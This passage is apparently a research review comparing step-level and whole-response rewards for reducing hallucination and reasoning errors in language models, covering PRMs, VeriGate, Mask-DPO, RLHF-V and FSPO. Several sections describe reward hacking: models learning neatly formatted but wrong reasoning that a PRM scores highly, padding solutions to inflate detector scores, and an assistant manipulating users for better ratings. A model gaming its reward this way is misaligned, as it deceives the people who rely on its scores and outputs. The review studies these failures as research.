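The reward models' scores also helped decide when not to answer. Uesato and colleagues had the fine-tuned model, with PRM selection, decline the 30% of problems on which its selected solution scored lowest. The error rate fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered, and declining half of the problems lowered it to 1.5%. Declining 30% cut errors about fivefold for the fine-tuned model with either reward model, but only threefold for the few-shot model after final-answer RL. The scores may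 be more reliable when the steps are sound, though Uesato and colleagues say this needs more investigation. The language model itself did not learn to say "I don't know", because the abstention came from a threshold applied afterwards.

All of the systems got 60% to 70% of final answers wrong on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder set that none of them had trained on. Their error rates showed no visible pattern by type of supervision.

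### Why mathematics may understate the difference

Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome supervision to differ less in mathematics than in other tasks. A wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly discourages wrong steps. In other tasks, bad behaviour may earn the reward. They give the example of an assistant that gets better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

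Later evidence fits this. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared how often models are right for bad reasons in two tasks. One task was solving the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and the other was criticising two responses to a prompt and picking the better one. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics. In the picking task, around 20% to 30% of correct choices generally came with a flawed critique, and the figure was 44% for one 7-billion-parameter judge model. The researchers explain that a guess between two options is often right, whereas a guess at a numerical answer rarely is. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading, and it judged critiques by their similarity to what a human had written, so a valid point that the human didn't raise could have counted as a flaw.

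Trivia seems closer to the picking task, because Atmakuru and Goyal found many false statements in responses with correct final answers. A step reward should therefore have more false statements to remove outside mathematics. But the false steps have to be recognised first, and a reader can't identify a wrong birthday just by checking the working, as they can with a wrong sum.

### Ranking solutions instead of training the model

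*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) describes the research behind OpenAI's 2023 announcement. It opens by discussing hallucination and models that "invent facts in moments of uncertainty", but its experiments measure something narrower than hallucination.

A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH. A reward model then chose one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The process-supervised reward model (PRM) chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of problems, and the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) did so for 72.4%, a difference of 29 problems. A majority vote, which takes the most common final answer, was correct for 69.6%.

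Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model (PRM) is better than an outcome reward model at picking out solutions with correct final answers, which is useful when it is practical to generate hundreds of solutions and keep only one. They did not train the generator with RL, so the experiment did not change how prone it was to error. They also did not count hallucinations or wrong steps, and if the PRM chose a solution that reached the right answer through a false step, they scored it as a success.

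The PRM scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each step being correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60. If one of the ten drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.06, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

The PRM clearly outperformed the ORM here, after roughly tying with it in the earlier comparison, because Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, harder problems and far more labels. Their annotators supplied about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly eighty times as many as Uesato and colleagues had used. They also selected which solutions to label, mostly choosing wrong ones that the current PRM had rated highly.

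This last choice muddies the comparison, because the PRM and the ORM learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM took the place of the human annotators. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- a verdict from the large PRM on each step, up to the first mistake
- one verdict from the large PRM on the whole solution
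- a check of the final answer

Reward models trained on step labels performed best at every training-set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, ahead of the final-answer check, which passes solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Comparing step labels with whole-solution labels is close to the clean test proposed earlier, because the checker and criterion stay the same and only the unit being labelled changes. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, but only step labels show where an incorrect one goes wrong. Knowing the location of the mistake evidently helps a reward model learn. This experiment does not show whether it also helps a generator trained against that reward model.

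The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams. Its choices were right on 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote. On the physics, chemistry and calculus exams, the ORM did worse than the majority vote. These exams require some factual knowledge as well as reasoning, but solutions were again graded by their final answers.

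### One detector for each kind of error

A PRM usually gives each step a single score, regardless of the type of error. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, instead use six detectors, each for one type of hallucination. To create training data, they had Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, find steps in correct solutions where a given type of error could plausibly occur and write versions containing that error.

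They then compared the detectors with GPT-3.5 on solutions that three graduate students had annotated. The comparison uses F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged steps that are wrong with the share of wrong steps that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Type of error in a step | Six detectors | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the problem | 0.526 | 0.442 |
| Contradicts other steps or the answer | 0.575 | 0.552 |
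| Ignores the instruction | 0.513 | 0.510 |
| Miscalculation or invalid inference | 0.377 | 0.377 |
| Contradicts known facts | 0.426 | 0.487 |
| Makes an unverifiable claim | 0.484 | 0.840 |

The abstract says that the detectors outperform GPT-3.5, but their average is lower. They score higher where the evidence of an error is in the problem or the solution, and lower on the bottom two rows, which are the closest to factual hallucination. Li, Luo and Du attribute the lower scores to the detectors' smaller size and limited world knowledge. Training on step labels therefore did not make up for facts the detectors lacked.

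The detectors did better when used to choose among 64 solutions. With one base model, they chose correct solutions for 94% of GSM8K problems and 57% of MATH problems, compared with 89% and 53% for an ordinary PRM. The paper describes test samples of 100 problems from each set, so the gaps are only four or five problems. As in the OpenAI study, nobody trained the generator, and "mitigating" hallucination meant selecting a better answer.

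The scoring rule would need to change before being used as a training reward, because a model could raise its score by padding its solutions. Each of the six detectors adds one point for every step it does not flag and subtracts one for every step it flags. A solution with ten clean steps scores 60. A solution with twelve steps, one of them flagged by a single detector, scores 70, because the eleven clean steps add six points each and the flagged step still adds four.

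### When the model learns to please the scorer

Choosing among finished solutions is a fairly easy test of a scorer. RL is a harder test because it keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises the score, so the model tends to learn outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training for this reason. It also objected to PRMs because it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to label whether a given step is correct.

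Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, likewise name reward gaming and high compute requirements as the main reasons PRMs see limited use in RL. They say PRM-based methods need more than 20 times as many sampled responses as final-answer supervision. For example, labelling a ten-step solution by sampling eight continuations from each step takes 80 extra samples. They propose combining PRM scores with rewards for the right answer and the right format, and report that this raised both accuracy and PRM scores. But the higher PRM scores are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the model may have learned to exploit the PRM.

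Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) demonstrate this gaming in *VeriGate*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using the product of a PRM's step scores as the reward for the whole response. On a set of hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. In one example, a response to a problem about nested circles and squares began by carefully restating the problem and then worked through neatly numbered steps. It scored well with the PRM, but its reasoning contained a basic error and its answer was wrong.

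Scores from a second PRM not used in this training support the same conclusion. The model trained on the product of scores averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in its training and 0.03 under the second.

Their own method, VeriGate, lets the PRM in only when every response in a group is wrong and GRPO therefore has nothing to learn from. This happened for 45.6% of MATH problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, and still for 39.9% after a full pass through the data. For these groups VeriGate switches to step scores. If any response is right, it uses ordinary final-answer GRPO. Where the PRM does take over, VeriGate adds up the scores from each step onwards, as *DeepSeekMath* does, but it normalises these totals instead of the individual scores:

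$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k, \qquad A_j = \frac{c_j - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

Here $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$, $S$ is the number of steps in the response, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step of every response in the group.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if all the totals $c_j$ in a group are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Training therefore doesn't reward a trick that inflates all the totals equally, though it still rewards one that lifts one response above the others. The formula can also favor earlier steps over later ones that the PRM rated the same. If every response has four steps and the PRM gives each step 0.5, the totals are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training would encourage the first step and discourage the last.

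Agrawal and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems. These are simple averages of their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all final answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| Step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Step scores, only when all final answers are wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

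The third and fifth rows use the same PRM at the same moments and differ by about one point. The main difference between them is whether the model receives the PRM's scores as one number or step by step. Restricting when the PRM is used adds six points with step scores and nearly 17 with the product of scores. Results for the 7-billion-parameter model are closer together, at 42.0% for final-answer GRPO, 40.9% for the product of scores and 43.6% for VeriGate. Gaming therefore damaged the smaller model severely and the larger one rather little.

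The abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12%, which match averages of the relative improvements on each test set. Small sets can dominate such an average. The bigger model's largest relative gain, about 50%, corresponds to one more correct answer in a 30-problem competition. The evidence that VeriGate makes the steps themselves sounder comes from the second PRM, which gave it an average of 0.14, against 0.03 for the product of scores. No human checked the steps, and that comparison has no figure for final-answer GRPO.

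### Better answers with worse steps

A step reward can fail even when there is no learned scorer to exploit. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K with GRPO. For the process reward, a program compared the calculation in each step with those in the worked solution. It returned the share that matched, with a penalty for responses that were much too long. The outcome reward was the usual check of the final answer, and they also tried weighted mixtures of the two.

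| Reward | Correct final answers | Valid reasoning | Deviation from reference length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 33.1% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.64 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.49 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.49 |

Accuracy was ten points higher with the process reward than with the outcome reward. According to the abstract, the process reward also gave more valid steps and solutions closer to the reference length, but the paper's results show the opposite. Of the four systems, the process-only model had the fewest valid solutions, and its solutions were furthest from the reference length. The later discussion is more consistent with these results and includes the caveat that process rewards "can destabilize reasoning trajectories".

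Both halves of this result make sense given how the reward works. It averages the step scores into one number per response, which gives partial credit but still rewards the response as a whole. A response with three of four calculations right gets 0.75, so the model can learn even when every final answer in the group is wrong. The reward also uses every intermediate number in the worked solutions, while the outcome reward uses only the last. That could well explain the better accuracy. But the program checks only the calculations, not the words around them. It would pass the step that says there are two days in a day, because six times two is 12.

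Palandye and colleagues trained each model once and judged validity on only 45 problems, so 22% is 10 solutions and 40% is 18. They call the accuracy gap indicative rather than confirmed. The mixture with 10% outcome reward kept most of the accuracy and produced 27 valid solutions, compared with 25 for the model before any RL.

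## Feedback on sentences compared with one preference per response

The mathematics experiments compared step rewards with final-answer rewards, so their results may not carry over to chatbots trained on human preferences. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a better guide to that case. The researchers had the same annotators mark errors inside answers and choose between whole answers, then trained the same model on each kind of feedback. On their project page, they liken their sentence rewards to OpenAI's process reward.

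### The same annotators, two kinds of feedback

The questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. Wu and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages with each question. Annotators judged facts against these passages, so the study measured faithfulness hallucination. It used 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the development questions. Fifteen screened annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, marked wrong or unverifiable facts, and noted missing information. For the preference data, annotators from the same group saw four answers to each question and compared all six pairs. They could call a tie, and they based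 their choices on any errors they found but did not mark them.

Marking errors and choosing preferences each took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65, or roughly $5,500 for all 3,353 questions. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. Annotators agreed more often on error marks than on preferences. When two people checked the same answers, they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time.

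The marks trained three reward models. One judges relevance in each "sub-sentence" (a piece of text between commas or semicolons), one judges the facts in each sentence, and one scores the completeness of the whole answer. The relevance and factual models return +1 for a clean piece of text and −1 for a faulty one. PPO then uses this reward for token $a_t$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x, y, j) \; - \; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

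Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for piece $j$ of the answer, $L_k$ is the number of pieces it scores, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of piece $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ applies the score only at that token. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term penalises drift from the fine-tuned model.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers that it takes longer, and adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. The false first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factual accuracy. The true second sentence gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the answer gets another +0.3 for completeness. Under preference RLHF, the whole answer gets a single score, which is −0.35 in their example.

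PPO passes some of each reward back to earlier tokens, so the reward for a true sentence could cancel the penalty on a false one before it. But with the settings used here, the direct effect of a reward shrinks by at least 5% with each token back. At most 36% remains after twenty tokens, so most of the credit stays near the sentence that received the reward.

The weights are surprisingly tolerant of relevant falsehoods. Suppose the factual reward model passes a sentence with probability $p$. Leaving aside completeness and drift, a relevant sentence with a single clause earns on average

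$$0.3 + 0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.2$$

Adding such a sentence raises the expected reward whenever $p$ is above 0.2. An irrelevant sentence changes the expected reward by $p - 0.8$, so it helps only when its chance of passing is above 0.8. These weights discourage a true but irrelevant sentence more than a doubtful but relevant one.

### Fewer factual errors than preference RLHF

People marked errors in the answers to 200 test questions. They found factual errors in a smaller share of the text after sentence-level training than after preference RLHF, which in turn had far fewer than the initial fine-tuned model. The reward models' own scores on the full test set put the systems in the same order:

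| Training | Sentences that pass on facts | Sub-sentences that pass on relevance | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 written answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.053 |
| All written answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.044 |
| Preference RLHF | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.101 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 76.0% | 63.7% | −0.231 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.139 |
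| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 86.0% | 42.5% | 0.241 |

These scores favour the separate rewards because the models that supplied those rewards also did the scoring. The human ratings are better evidence, but annotators did not check irrelevant text for factual errors, so they marked false statements in it only as irrelevant.

Preference RLHF also improved on the initial model, by nearly half of the 6.7 points gained by the main version of the separate rewards. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the RL stage had apparently increased the share of answers with made-up information. The difference may be that Wu and colleagues gave their annotators the source passages and a human-written answer, and told them to compare answers by their errors. Ordinary preference data rarely involves that much checking, so this was probably a stronger baseline than a typical chatbot's RLHF, at least for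 faithfulness.

The overall difference in quality was small. Annotators preferred the answer from the model trained with separate rewards on 61 of the 200 questions and the one from the preference RLHF model on 49, with 90 ties. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Why the finer unit cannot take all the credit

The comparison is better controlled than most because the annotators and the price stayed the same. But both the unit and the content of the feedback changed. One model learned from a separate, heavily weighted score for factual accuracy, and the other from an overall preference in which accuracy was one consideration among many.

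The content of the feedback clearly mattered. In the table, raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the factual score to 76.0%, below that of preference RLHF. The model still receives rewards for each clause and sentence at that setting, so anyone who tried only that setting would have concluded that finer feedback makes answers less factual.

Wu and colleagues also removed the factual reward model. On the development set, the share of sentences that passed on facts fell to 64.0%, compared with 73.5% before any RL and 82.5% with all three rewards. The model tended to answer directly without using the passages and made up a lot, even though it still received detailed feedback on relevance. A step reward evidently reduces hallucination only if part of it measures hallucination, and can increase it otherwise.

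The reward models also differed in accuracy. The one trained on preferences predicted the annotators' choice in only 57.2% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. The completeness model, which also scores whole answers, got 70.9% of its own pairs right. So scoring whole answers can work if the question is specific enough, and some of preference RLHF's disadvantage probably came from asking a vague question.

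A third training run would have helped to separate these effects by using the same reward models for facts, relevance and completeness, but giving their total as a single reward at the end of the answer. Without that run, the study supports using error marks in place of preferences, but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from scoring each sentence.

The factual reward model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and its mistakes often involved sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, so the trained model may have become more faithful partly by learning to copy. In one example, about when France joined the American Revolution, its answer reproduces the passage almost word for word. Copying is a good way to stay faithful to a source, but it won't help a model that has to answer from memory.

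### One scorer, two ways of delivering the score

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues did hold the content fixed, though it concerned toxic language instead of hallucination. They trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without being offensive. Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, supplied both rewards. In one run, the complete text $y$ received $1 - P(y)$, where $P$ is its toxicity score. In the other, each sentence received the fall in toxicity that it caused. The sentence rewards add up as follows:

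$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \big[P(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - P(y_1 \ldots y_j)\big] = P(\varnothing) - P(y)$$

The intermediate scores cancel. $P(\varnothing)$, the score before the model writes anything, does not depend on what it writes, so both rewards rank finished texts identically and differ only in when the model receives the information.

Average worst-case toxicity over four samples was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per text, and 0.081 with a reward per sentence. The sentence-level run had a weaker penalty for drift, which Wu and colleagues found lowers toxicity at some cost to fluency. But its text was also more fluent by their measure, so the weaker penalty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Toxicity also fell faster in the sentence-level run, as expected if the finer reward mainly makes learning easier, and a longer run with the single reward might have narrowed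 the gap.

### Masking sentences in preference pairs

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on factual hallucination. Ordinary DPO trains on pairs of responses, making everything in the preferred response more likely and everything in the rejected response less likely, including the preferred response's false sentences and the rejected response's true ones. Mask-DPO leaves those sentences out.

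They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had it write several responses to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model that many of the same researchers had trained to detect hallucinations, labelled each sentence true or false. The response with the highest share of true sentences became the preferred one, $y_w$, and the one with the lowest share became $y_l$. Mask-DPO then computes

$$M_w = \sum_{i \in \text{true}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j \in \text{false}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

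where the first sum runs over sentences in $y_w$, the second over sentences in $y_l$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta(M_w - M_l))$, which falls as the true sentences become more likely and the false ones less likely.

If the Shelley answer were the preferred response, ordinary DPO would raise the probability of "She died in 1871" along with that of the two true sentences. Mask-DPO would skip the false sentence. This is milder than a negative reward, because training directly lowers the probability of a false sentence only when it appears in the rejected response, $y_l$. The masked sentence stays in the context, so the model is still trained to write a true sentence after a false one.

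Gu and colleagues tested the models on 177 questions about topics absent from the training data. They scored the answers with ANAH-v2 and with FActScore, the claim-by-claim measure of precision that Lin and colleagues used. For comparison, they trained the same model with an earlier DPO method that used FActScore to build its preference pairs.

| Training | True sentences (ANAH-v2) | Number of false sentences (ANAH-v2) | Claim precision (FActScore) |
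|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 476 | 19.4% |
| DPO, pairs built with FActScore | 56.8% | 499 | 22.7% |
| DPO, pairs built with ANAH-v2 | 68.4% | 206 | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO, pairs built with ANAH-v2 | 77.5% | 161 | 25.6% |

In the last two rows, the labeller and the content checked are the same, and only the unit of feedback differs. Mask-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO, nine points under ANAH-v2 and two under FActScore, can therefore be attributed to the finer unit. Mask-DPO's answers also kept more true sentences (548 against 447), which is consistent with a method that stops penalising them.

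Whole-response training accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement on each measure. The increase reported in the abstract, from 49.19% to 77.53%, includes that gain. A developer who switched from ordinary preferences to whole-response factuality scores might therefore get most of the benefit without using sentence-level labels in the loss, although a person or an automated system would still have to check the sentences to produce the scores.

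ANAH-v2 supplied all the labels and also gave the higher scores in evaluation, so training may only have taught Llama to write sentences that ANAH-v2 rates as correct. Gu and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this concern. Even when scored by FActScore, DPO with ANAH-v2 pairs did slightly better than the method that had used FActScore itself. But ANAH-v2 rates more than three-quarters of Mask-DPO's sentences as correct, while FActScore rates only about a quarter of its claims as correct. The direction of the result looks secure, but its size depends heavily on the checker.

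The choice of responses can also matter more than masking. When Gu and colleagues let Llama consult a reference document while writing the preferred responses but not the others, Mask-DPO's score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's, and the number of false sentences rose from 476 to 1,347. Lin and colleagues had seen similar damage with ordinary DPO, and masking false sentences did not prevent it.

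### Did the model learn facts or learn to say less?

The training and test topics did not overlap, so Mask-DPO could not have taught the model the test answers individually. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model stores related topics close together, mixes them up when it hallucinates, and separates them better after training. As evidence, they had the model answer each question up to 256 times, before and after training, and kept the response that ANAH-v2 rated highest. If training had only made existing good answers more common, they argue, the untrained model should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. The gap shrank from 23 points with one attempt to 13 with 256, but most of the narrowing came early and the gap never closed.

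At least some of the results fit a simpler explanation, which is that the model dropped doubtful claims and lost some correct ones with them. On 183 requests for biographies, a task outside the training data, claim precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The 256-attempt test can't rule out this explanation, because a short, cautious response scores well on the share of true sentences. There is also no biography result for ordinary DPO with the same labels, so the benefit of the mask on that task is unknown.

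### Human corrections in a vision-language model

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used human feedback to reduce hallucination in a model that describes images. Annotators rewrote the parts of responses that did not match the picture, instead of ranking the responses. They corrected responses to about 1,400 prompts, changing an average of 2.65 segments in each. The researchers then used a variant of DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected text, giving the changed words five times as much weight.

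The RLHF-V abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in hallucination relative to Muffin, the starting model, but this covers only hallucinated objects. On 146 test prompts, people found such objects in 33.6% of Muffin's responses (about 49) and 21.9% of RLHF-V's (about 32). For hallucinations of all types, the rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of about 26%. Half of that fall came from extra fine-tuning on a set of human-labelled questions about images, before the model was trained on any corrections.

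LLaVA-RLHF, which other researchers had trained with standard RLHF on 10,000 human preferences, had hallucination rates of 37.7% for objects and 72.6% overall. People labelled the data for both systems, but the starting models and training methods differed as well as the unit of feedback, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that unit.

Yu and colleagues came closer by training their own model, Muffin, on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preferences about hallucination. Training it on only 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. However, corrections contain more information than a mark or a ranking because they include what the model should have written, which a negative reward does not. The corrections were also made to Muffin's responses, and Gu and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter, since Mask-DPO reached only 59.4% when it used another model's responses.

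Giving corrected words extra weight made little difference. Ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave an overall hallucination rate of 57.5%, which is about three more responses with hallucinations out of 146 than with the extra weight. The small difference makes sense because the corrections already focus training on what changed. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the first change, so everything before it cancels out of the DPO loss.

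### How rarely standard RLHF is the baseline

Of these experiments and the ones in mathematics, only Wu and colleagues' compared two models that started from the same weights, one trained with standard RLHF and the other with rewards for smaller pieces of text. Uesato, Agrawal, Palandye and their colleagues used final-answer baselines. Gu and colleagues trained their baseline on preference pairs, but a hallucination detector chose the pairs. LLaVA-RLHF is an RLHF baseline, but it started from a different model.

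Recent work on hallucinated reasoning continues this pattern. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares its step rewards with GRPO on final answers, supervised training and an earlier method that scores reasoning steps, but not with RLHF on human preferences. The choice of baselines is sensible for a reasoning model, which developers usually train with RL on final answers.

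The one suitable comparison is also old, and it used T5-large, which was a small model even in 2023. When Wu and colleagues read ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, they found them mostly factual, though short on background. A reward for faithfulness has less room to improve a larger model that makes fewer errors with the passages it is given, so the gap between the two kinds of feedback could be smaller or disappear.

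*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) returns to human judgements of parts of a response. The model rewrites the spans that people disliked, from left to right, and then learns from each pair of successive versions. The paper reports better results than training on ordinary choices between two responses. However, its claim is about learning preferences more efficiently, and people can dislike a span for many reasons other than falsehood.

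## Rewarding reasoning steps checked against a supplied text

Wu and colleagues relied on people to mark errors. RL on a reasoning model produces too much text for people to check, because the model writes several new responses to every question and each can be dozens of sentences long. Two recent methods, FSPO and FaithRL, instead use an automatic checker that compares each sentence of the reasoning with a supplied text. The main baseline for both is again final-answer RL.

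### What HHEM measures

Both methods use HHEM-2.1 (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), a small model from the software company Vectara. It scores from 0 to 1 how well one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Vectara calls a hypothesis hallucinated if the premise does not support it. Vectara suggests a quick test with the premise "The capital of France is Berlin" and the hypothesis "The capital of France is Paris". HHEM should flag the hypothesis, even though it is true. HHEM therefore detects faithfulness hallucinations, and is a good guide to factual ones only if the supplied text is accurate and covers the point.

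HHEM is fast enough to run inside a training loop. According to Vectara, the open version takes less than 1.5 seconds on a desktop processor for a pair totaling 2,000 tokens. Vectara also has a newer commercial version, HHEM-2.3, which its *Hallucination Detection* describes as significantly better than the open one.

Nie and colleagues, who developed FaithRL, had master's students check the reasoning in 200 responses sentence by sentence. Measured against the students' judgements, HHEM-2.1 had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%. If these figures refer to unsupported sentences, HHEM missed about one in six of them, and about one in seven of the sentences it flagged was supported.

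### How FSPO changes the sign of a reward

Li and Ng designed FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization) to correct the weaknesses that their theory attributes to final-answer rewards. They trained on 2,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and on about 8,000 mathematics problems, for which they used ordinary GRPO. For the Wikipedia questions, the model receives only the question and reasons from memory, and a checker grades its reasoning against the passages.

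Each sentence $j$ of the reasoning gets a label $f_j$, which is 1 if the passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with filler such as "Aha" or "Wait". Li and Ng do not explain how they get three labels from HHEM's single score. The cut-offs matter because a low score means only that the passages don't support the sentence, which is true of both "Wait" and a wrong date.

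The reward for a response $y$ with $N$ sentences is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts these rewards into one advantage $A$ per response in the usual way. FSPO then flips the sign of $A$ for any sentence whose label disagrees with it, meaning a contradicted sentence in an above-average response or a supported sentence in a below-average one. Li and Ng set this out as a list of cases, which reduces to

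$$\hat{A}_j = \begin{cases} f_j\,|A| & \text{if } f_j \neq 0 \\ A & \text{if } f_j = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model writes four responses to a question, each with three sentences. A and B have the right final answer, and C and D have a wrong one. The average reward is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.86, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Sentence labels | Reward | Final-answer GRPO | Same reward, no flip | FSPO |
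|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1, −1, 1 | 1.33 | +1, +1, +1 | +0.48, +0.48, +0.48 | +0.48, −0.48, +0.48 |
| B (right) | 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | +1, +1, +1 | +1.26, +1.26, +1.26 | +1.26, +1.26, +1.26 |
| C (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −1, −1, −1 | −0.29, −0.29, −0.29 | +0.29, +0.29, −0.29 |
| D (wrong) | −1, 0, 0 | −0.33 | −1, −1, −1 | −1.45, −1.45, −1.45 | −1.45, −1.45, −1.45 |

Final-answer GRPO reinforces A's false sentence as strongly as its true ones. Averaging the sentence labels into the reward weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because A still scores above the group average. Only the flip makes the false sentence less likely. It also stops C's two true sentences from being penalised, as they are under the other rewards because C's answer is wrong.

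Oddly, the rule makes the size of a sentence's advantage depend on how far the whole response's reward is from the average, in either direction. If D's labels were −1, 1 and −1, its reward would still be −0.33 and all four responses would keep the same advantages. But D's one true sentence would get +1.45, more than any sentence gets in B, the only flawless response.

Li and Ng also write that the gradient is strictly non-zero whenever the reasoning contains a supported or contradicted sentence. By their formula, this is false when the response's advantage is zero, because flipping the sign of zero still gives zero. FSPO therefore can't help a model that always writes the same wrong response, which is how a model gets stuck in their theory. It can still help a model whose answers are all wrong if its reasoning varies, because the responses' average labels then usually differ.

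### What FSPO improved

Li and Ng trained three models and tested each on the three hallucination benchmarks they had used to compare existing models. The table gives scores before and after FSPO, and higher is better.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
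| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

The largest gains are on HaluEval-QA, which tests whether a model can pick out the false answer from a pair and is weak evidence of how often it would write one. Two of the models also scored well below chance before training, so part of their improvement may come from learning the required format, which they could also learn from any final-answer reward.

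TruthfulQA and HalluQA are more relevant, because the model writes its own answer and another model judges whether it is truthful. The table shows gains of 12 to 30 points on these benchmarks, but it compares FSPO with models that had no further training, so it can't separate the effect of checking sentences from the effect of RL in general.

Li and Ng compared FSPO with plain GRPO in a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. One run used only the final-answer reward, another used the combined reward without the flip, and the last used full FSPO. The last two runs used the same checker and criterion but differed in whether each sentence got its own advantage, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of step-level feedback. Li and Ng report that FSPO clearly beat both alternatives on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, but they show these results only as curves and include none for TruthfulQA or HalluQA.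 FSPO's measured advantage over GRPO in avoiding false answers therefore comes from HaluEval-QA, a multiple-choice test.

They also found that FSPO's reasoning had a much higher factuality score than GRPO's at a similar length. This result bears more directly on what the model writes, but FSPO appears to have trained the model to raise that same score.

Accuracy on HaluEval-QA improved when Li and Ng increased the number of training questions with passages from 1,000 to 2,000, but results were mediocre with 4,000 and 8,000. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell with 8,000, perhaps because factual questions made up a larger share of the training.

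### Unsupported reasoning behind supported answers

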